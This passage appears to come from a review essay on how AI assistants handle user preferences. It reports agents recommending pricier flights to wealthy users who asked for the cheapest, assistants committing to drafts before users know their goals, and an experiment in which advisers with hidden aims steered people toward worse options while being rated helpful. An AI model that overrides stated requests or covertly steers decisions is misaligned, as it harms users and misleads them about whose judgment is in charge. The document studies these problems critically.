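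These gaps do not show that anyone got a worse deal. A rich traveller who mentions a meeting may well prefer a comfortable seat, and a poorer one may be glad to see cheap flights first. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this and put more weight on tests in which the user asked for the cheapest option. In those tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, while the gap for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was only about $20. The paper's conclusion that agents override users' preferences in most cases is too strong for these figures, but Gemini's error was large, and the agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper option existed.

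The researchers suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can afford. Bayes' rule shows why an explicit request should outweigh such a guess. Suppose 70% of wealthy travellers care more about comfort than price. Suppose also that 2% of these travellers would ask for the cheapest flight, compared with 50% of those who care more about price. The probability that a wealthy traveller who asks for the cheapest flight really wants comfort is

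0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.09

The agent may be wrong to recommend business class even if it is right that the user is rich and that most rich people want comfort. It can tell from the user's wealth that they can afford the ticket, but it has to look at the request to learn what they want from this purchase.

Priyanshu and colleagues add an objection that applies even if the user likes the more expensive seat. On their view, permission to access information covers only particular uses of it. Someone who gives an agent access to their inbox to sort mail has not agreed to let it choose flights based on a pension statement.

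Blocking access to financial attributes reduced the gap for flights to between about $10 and $20 in the more capable models. Blocking other attributes did not reliably narrow gaps and sometimes widened them. When GPT-5.5 could not look up employment, its insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because it relied more on the remaining financial information.

When agents had to infer the user's wealth from a full inbox, the gap in flight prices was on average a third as large as when they could look it up. But Claude Opus 4.8's gap rose from $59 with the full inbox to $248 when it could open only two emails. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and with the two-email limit it opened both of the financial emails in 97% of trials. A user who restricts an agent's access may therefore give it more one-sided information.

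A firm price limit worked better than the word "cheapest" and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent can also find financial information and make little use of it, as GPT-5-nano did when recommending flights. All of these tests used imaginary users, a single request and a simple division into rich and poor, whereas real users could object to a recommendation and ask again.

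### Goals that are not yet formed

Someone who asks for the cheapest flight has a goal in mind, but *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often approach an assistant before they know what they want. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep, and wakes to a flood.

According to one argument, writers decide what to say in stages. They may begin with a vague topic, try several angles and make an outline before drafting. With an assistant, they can type "write an essay about this" at the first stage. People do this because they prefer quick results to planning, overestimate how much the assistant can infer, or cannot yet put what they want into words. A model that has learned to follow instructions treats the request as complete and makes the remaining decisions itself.

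Jo and colleagues describe three possible results. The assistant may carry out a task before the user has worked out what it should achieve. The user may be satisfied at first but worse off later. Or the user may anchor on the first draft and consider only small changes to it.

Assistance games assume that the person knows the goal θ from the start and the assistant has to discover it. If the person has not yet settled on a goal, this assumption fails, and clarifying questions cannot recover θ. They may still help the person form a goal, but the assistant's choice of questions then influences what that goal becomes.

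The proposed remedy is to fit the help to the user's stage of work.

1. The assistant identifies the kind of task and the stages it normally involves.
2. It estimates the user's current stage from what they have already produced and how specific their request is.
3. It chooses help suited to that stage, and shows the user which stage it has inferred so that they can correct it.
4. It moves to another stage when the user is ready, including back to an earlier one.

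If the sales manager does not yet know what Thursday's meeting is meant to decide, the assistant might offer two possible angles for the report. Once the manager has an outline, it could write the draft. When the stage is unclear, the assistant should gather more context if doing so lowers

expected cost of a wrong response + λ × cost of gathering context

Here λ is how much weight the designer gives to the user's time and patience.

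Jo and colleagues have not built this system. They tried two existing methods on a few scenarios in writing, education and advice. One, CollabLLM, often produced a polished answer before the user had made the important decisions. The other, STaR-GATE, tended to ask generic questions. These examples illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

Measuring it is also difficult. Their proposed score for premature execution adds up, over the conversation,

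commitment × (1 − user's clarity) × revision burden

Commitment and clarity run from 0 to 1. If the assistant writes a full report (commitment 1) for a manager with little idea of what it is for (clarity 0.2), and the manager spends 60 minutes revising it, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.2) × 60 = 48. But if the manager accepts the report unchanged, the score is 0, even though the assistant may have made every decision. A second score, for anchoring, measures how closely the final work resembles the assistant's early suggestions. This score can overstate the assistant's influence, because the work will also resemble the suggestions if the assistant correctly guessed what the user wanted. Herdagdelen and colleagues could distinguish influence from good guessing only because they had assigned the suggestions at random.

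### Whether a good guess is good enough

Jo and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view that assistants should save people effort. A draft gives people something to react to, which can help them discover what they want, and many users would rather fix a draft than answer questions.

Suppose an assistant guesses right 80% of the time, a wrong guess takes ten minutes to correct, and answering a question takes three. Guessing costs the user 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, so the assistant should guess. But suppose the user notices only 40% of the wrong guesses, and each one they miss costs an hour later. The average cost of guessing is then

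0.2 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60) = 8 minutes

Guessing is easier to justify when the user can easily see a mistake. A Minecraft player can see that a wall is too high and break a block. But when an agent chooses yield per hectare as the measure, the analyst sees a sound analysis with no error that would prompt a second look.

The agent was still useful in the trial. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. An agent can evidently reduce technical errors while making decisions the analyst never considers.

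Delegating more can also make work harder to check. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less of the test. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI help lowered comprehension scores, except when people used it for explanations instead of delegating the work.

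Both studies suggest that a user who delegates a decision may struggle to correct it later. Because both gave people a defined task, they do not test whether an early draft stops someone from forming their own goal. The effort-saving view is strongest for choices the user can judge quickly, such as a report's layout, and weakest for choices such as what the report should measure.

### Showing assumptions and discounting influenced choices

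An assistant could list the assumptions behind its work and explain what would change if they were different. The agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering one themselves. Turner thinks a carefully written file of standing instructions could make an agent do much of this. The trial varied only which option the agent favoured, so it tested none of these remedies.

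In one study, participants who had already taken a position kept it only 40% of the time when the agent disagreed. This is some indirect evidence that asking users for their view first may not protect it for long. But the participants had chosen whether to state a position, and their agents argued for only one side.

Instructions to an agent may also work better for some behaviours than others. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that helps people reflect on their careers. Its behaviour changed with rules that someone could check from its replies, such as a limit on length or on giving advice. A user can easily check whether an assistant has listed its assumptions, but not whether it has left out an important one.

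Developers also can't rely on user satisfaction to detect when an assistant has influenced a decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about hypothetical decisions such as buying a fitness tracker. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. Unlike the agent in the farming trial, these advisers were meant to mislead, but the ratings would be just as poor a guide to influence that isn't meant to mislead.

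An assistant that learns from its user's choices should also give less weight to the ones it has influenced. The trial's figures give a rough idea of how much less. Participants who had taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, and the 53-point effect implies that they switched about 7% of the time when it agreed. Suppose the agent favours option A, and an observer initially thinks the analyst is equally likely to have preferred A or B before hearing from the agent.

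| Analyst's final choice | Probability they preferred it beforehand, ignoring the agent's influence | Probability allowing for the influence |
|---|---|---|
| A, which the agent favoured | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| B, which the agent opposed | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The middle column assumes that people switch 7% of the time whatever the agent says. Once the observer allows for the agent's influence, agreement is weak evidence of what the analyst preferred, and disagreement is much stronger evidence. If the analyst had no earlier preference, neither agreeing nor disagreeing can reveal one.

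Ignoring the influence does more harm when an assistant remembers past choices. If it treats five accepted suggestions as five independent choices, the odds that the user already preferred its default rise to about 400,000 to 1. If it accounts for the switching rates in the trial, they rise only to about 9 to 1. CLIPS, the assistant that combined instructions with actions, left its own actions out of the evidence. That would not be enough here, because the user's response also reflects what the assistant said.

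The assistant should not discount every change of mind, since a user who has heard a good argument may be right to change theirs. The assistant has to make a normative assumption about whether to serve the earlier view or the later one, because the user's choices don't determine the answer.

None of these studies tested an assistant that discounts choices in this way. Researchers tested only two of this section's remedies, the privacy blocks and the price limits, both with imaginary users. Developers could estimate how strongly an assistant influences real users by randomising which option it presents first. Herdagdelen and colleagues randomised the advice itself, which is easier to justify for a fictional cooperative than for real farmers.
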